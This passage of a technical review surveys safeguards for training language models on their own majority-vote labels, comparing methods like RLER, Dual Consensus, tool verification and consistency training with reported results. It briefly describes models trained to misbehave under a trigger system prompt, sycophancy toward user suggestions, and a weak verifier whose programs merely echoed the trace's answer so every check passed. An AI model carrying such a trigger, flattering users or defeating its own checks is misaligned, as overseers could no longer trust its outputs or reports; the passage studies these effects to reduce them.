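| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Share of samples that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority labels | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
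| Known answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER closed about three quarters of the gap between training on majority labels and training on known answers. Removing the ensemble hurt performance more than removing any other part. The model trained on the agreement reward came last among the trained models in the table, even though that reward can reduce noise on individual problems, so a less noisy reward from the same model does not replace an independent judgment. RLER also kept improving as the training set grew from 8,000 to about a million problems. However, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one when each had eight attempts per problem, so it had lost some variety.

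The two models are probably not fully independent. Merging their weights is practical only if they are versions of the same network, so both probably carry the misconceptions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Where the pooled majority was wrong, RLER's choice of traces reduced the reward noise from 65.5% to 50.5%, which leaves about half of the reward wrong. If both models had learned the shirt shortcut, the pool would answer $100 as confidently as either model alone. An ensemble of unrelated models would be a stronger safeguard, though the researchers could not merge them in the same way.

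### Disturbing the model's own vote

Du and colleagues try to get a second opinion without a second model. Their method, Dual Consensus, first samples traces as usual. It then copies the model and takes one training step that makes the copy less likely to write what it has just written. For each token with probability *p*, the loss is

−log(1 − *p*),

which is largest for the tokens the model was most sure of. The disturbed copy, called the explorer, answers the problem again, and the label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares:

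score = 2 × first share × second share / (first share + second share)

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. Suppose the wrong answer, $100, starts at 50% and the right answer, $96, starts at 30%. If the disturbance cuts $100 to 15% but $96 only to 25%, the scores are 0.23 and 0.27, and the label changes to $96. If it halves both shares, the scores are 0.33 and 0.20, and the label stays at $100.

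Dual Consensus therefore works if the disturbance weakens wrong majority answers more than correct minority ones. The paper includes a proof that the method picks the right answer where a majority vote fails, but the proof relies on this assumption. There is little reason to expect it to hold when the wrong answer comes from a well-practiced shortcut, which may survive the disturbance better than a longer calculation that the model carries out less reliably. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails, and can reinforce the error, when both sets of samples share a bias.

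Traces that match the new label earn a reward of 1, and traces that match only the original majority answer earn 0.5 in case the new label is wrong. In the ten-sample example with the label corrected to $96, GRPO gives the $96 traces a weight of +1.3 and the $100 traces a weight of −0.1, so training reinforces the correct answer and only slightly discourages the original majority answer.

Du and colleagues used each method to train three models on about 14,000 of the DAPO problems and averaged the scores over eight tests, so theirs is the fairest comparison with *Co-rewarding*.

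| Source of labels | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 27.8% | 46.4% | 50.2% |
| Co-rewarding with rephrased problems | 30.6% | 46.7% | 50.2% |
| Co-rewarding with a slow teacher | 29.3% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Dual Consensus | 31.4% | 47.4% | 50.9% |
| Known answers | 31.5% | 47.8% | 53.5% |

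The safeguards helped Llama most, which had gained almost nothing from ordinary majority labels. On the largest model they made hardly any difference, and training on known answers still scored 2.6 points higher than the best safeguard.

Little of the benefit from Dual Consensus seems to come from better labels. On five of the tests, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.3% with the full method and 56.0% when a plain majority vote chose the label. Removing the half reward lowered the average to 55.4%. The method trains on the explorer's traces only when the model's samples have recently agreed more than half of the time. Dropping that rule had the largest effect of the three changes, lowering the average to 53.4%. The size of the disturbance also matters, since a step about three times as large as the best one lowered the score to 50.5%.

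### Spending a few true labels well

The labelers discussed so far all descend from the learner or closely resemble it. True labels don't depend on the learner, and there are better ways to use a small number of them than mixing them into each batch.

Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022), in *Don't Fear the Unlabelled*, use them to cancel the bias that pseudo-labels introduce. Labeled pictures can have pseudo-labels too, so a program can measure the pseudo-label loss on them and subtract it:

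total loss = loss on true labels + λ × (pseudo-label loss on unlabeled pictures − pseudo-label loss on labeled pictures)

If the labeled and unlabeled pictures come from the same source, the two terms in brackets cancel on average, so the total is an unbiased estimate of the loss on true labels alone. In the earlier example, where a classifier mistakes ships for planes, the subtraction removes the pseudo-labels' bias, so the classifier learns the true label even with enough unlabeled pictures to have made it learn the wrong one before. The unlabeled pictures still make the estimate less variable. Schmutz and colleagues found that corrected versions of pseudo-labeling and FixMatch were competitive with the usual methods and gave better-calibrated confidence.

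But the cancellation corrects only the kinds of mistake that occur among the labeled examples. A hundred discount problems with known answers would not correct the shortcut if the prices in every problem added up to $100. A counterpart of this approach for reasoning, if one exists, would subtract the update that majority labels produce on problems with known answers. No published experiment appears to have tried this.

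It therefore matters which problems people label. Active learning, a common approach, asks people about the problems on which the learner is least certain. This would miss a shortcut, because the learner applies it with confidence. Asking about problems on which the learner and a second, different labeler disagree works better. Suppose the shortcut fails on 5% of the problems, the second labeler disagrees with the learner on all of those, and the two also disagree on 10% of the rest because of other mistakes. About 5 of 100 problems chosen at random would expose the shortcut, compared with about 34 of 100 chosen from the disagreements. The gain disappears if the second labeler uses the shortcut too.

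### Checking the vote with a program

For many math problems, running a program can provide evidence about the answer that a majority vote cannot. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems, so ordinary majority labels are least reliable where a model has the most to learn. They added a verifier, a language model that reads each trace and writes a short Python program to solve the problem. If the program's output matches the trace's answer, the trace gets five votes instead of one. Training then rewards agreement with the winner of this weighted vote.

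In the ten-sample example, three traces end in $96 and five end in $100. If the verifier's programs always calculate 120 × 0.8, the $96 traces get 15 votes and the $100 traces get five. Even one $96 trace would beat two $100 traces.

Running a program guarantees that the arithmetic is right, but not that the verifier has chosen the right calculation. It could translate the shortcut into code, get 120 − 20 = 100, and confirm the wrong answer. If it does this for a fraction *s* of the traces and calculates correctly for the rest, the $100 traces get 5 + 20*s* votes on average and the $96 traces get 15 − 12*s*. The label is then usually right only if *s* is below about 31%. Liao and colleagues reduce the risk by instructing the verifier not to trust the trace and to work from the problem statement where possible.

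Tool verification beat ordinary majority labels by 1.5 to 2.9 points on five models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, averaged over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Within MATH-500, accuracy rose 0.2 points on the easiest problems and two points on the hardest. The AIME gain is only one and a half problems, but tool verification scored higher than majority labels for every model on every test.

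About half of that AIME gain did not depend on running code. A verifier the same size as the learner raised accuracy to 18.3% just by judging the traces, and to 20.8% when it also ran code. With a 7-billion-parameter verifier, the figures were 20.0% and 21.7%. Counting only verified traces worked worse than giving each of them five votes, probably because the verifier also rejects some right answers.

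Results also depend on whether the learner itself uses the tool. When Liao and colleagues let the learner run code while solving the problems and then took a majority vote, the learner did worse than with ordinary majority labels. They suggest that mistakes in using the tool became mixed up with mistakes in reasoning.

A weak verifier can lose its independence altogether. A 0.5-billion-parameter learner averaged 14.3% accuracy with a verifier of the same size, down from 15.7% with ordinary majority labels. The verifier often failed to follow its instructions and wrote a program that printed the answer from the trace, which always counted as confirmation, while other programs failed to run.

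### Reasoning written without the cue

The strongest evidence that self-generated traces can remove a known shortcut comes from Chua and colleagues' bias-augmented consistency training, in which the labeler and the learner had the same weights and differed only in their prompts. The labeler's prompt left out the user's suggestion, so the labeler could not follow it.

In the control, ordinary self-training without added suggestions reduced the effect of a suggestion from 23 percentage points to only 16, whereas consistency training reduced it to 3.

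The training also carried over to cues it did not include, though unevenly.

| Cue absent from training | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A wrongly answered example in the prompt | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| A wrong argument in the prompt | 67 | 72 | 59 |

The figures are percentage points of bias. Chua and colleagues suggest that a wrong argument is harder to resist because the model copies its steps, while most of the other cues only draw it toward an answer. Training with dozens of phrasings of the suggestion reduced bias on unfamiliar cues by an average of 37%, compared with 20% for a single phrasing. However, the trained model's answers still varied as much across paraphrases of a question as the control's.

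Accuracy on prompts without a cue fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control's fell to 61.1%, so the cue training itself did not cause the drop. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require repeating a user's mistake, such as quoting it exactly. This was presumably because the model had learned to disregard text that it needed for these tasks.

Irpan and colleagues later tested the idea on newer models, comparing training on traces from the model itself with training on older traces from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The older traces gave worse results on every model, from Gemma 2 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, except for a tie in resistance to suggestions on the smallest. GPT-3.5-Turbo was more independent of the learner, but it was also weaker, and the training data included its mistakes. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemini with its thinking turned off, so their Gemini results cover answers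 and not long reasoning traces.

They also tried matching the model's internal activations on the prompts with and without the cue, which reduced sycophancy about as well. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, matched the model's attention patterns, the weights that determine which earlier words it draws on. Averaged over five open models, this left only about 2% of the original bias on unfamiliar tests, much less than training on outputs did. But in another test, matching internal states made models write more distressed replies after repeated rejection, while training on outputs nearly eliminated those replies.

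One of their experiments comes closer to undoing an entrenched pattern. They fine-tuned three models on harmful examples under a particular system prompt, so that the models behaved badly with the prompt and well without it. They then trained the models to respond with the prompt as they had without it. Bad behavior fell to nearly zero under the prompt and also fell under paraphrases of it. However, this pattern was a learned response to a known prompt rather than a faulty method of calculation. A model that uses the shirt shortcut on every discount problem has no prompt under which it reasons well, so it could not supply its own corrections in this way.

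Developers can also require a minimum number of true labels, set confidence thresholds, assign credit for each step, penalize flawed traces that reach right answers, and stop training early.

| Safeguard | Error it treats | Evidence in pseudo-labeling | Evidence in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training, or rephrased problems | Mistakes tied to one view or wording | Blum and Mitchell: error fell from 11.1% to 5.0% | Du and colleagues: 0 to 2.8 points above majority labels |
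| Averaged teacher | Sudden drift and collapse | Tarvainen and Valpola: error of 4.35%, against 9.69% without averaging | Du and colleagues: from 0.2 points below majority labels to 1.5 above |
| Separate heads | Pseudo-labels that reinforce their own source | *Debiased Self-Training*: better than FixMatch on average | No known test |
| Restarts | Errors stored in the weights in earlier rounds | *Curriculum Labeling*: an important part of the method | Slowed political drift in generated news, from 71% to 65% |
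| Second model | Mistakes the two models do not share | Co-training is the closest case | Tan and colleagues: 4.5 points above majority labels |
| Temporary unlearning | Wrong majorities that a small disturbance breaks up | No known test | Du and colleagues: 0.7 to 3.6 points above majority labels, but little of it from better labels |
| Loss correction with true labels | Biases that also appear among the labeled examples | Schmutz and colleagues: competitive accuracy, better calibration | No known test |
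| Choosing what people label | Confident mistakes that votes do not reveal | FixMatch with one label per class: 78% accuracy with typical examples, chance with untypical ones | No known test |
| Tool verification | Wrong majorities that a calculation can expose | No close counterpart | Liao and colleagues: 1.5 to 2.9 points above majority labels, but worse with a very weak verifier |
| Training on reasoning written without the cue | Shortcuts triggered by a known, removable cue | FixMatch similarly labels a lightly altered picture and trains on a heavily altered one | Chua and colleagues: bias fell from 23 points to 3 |
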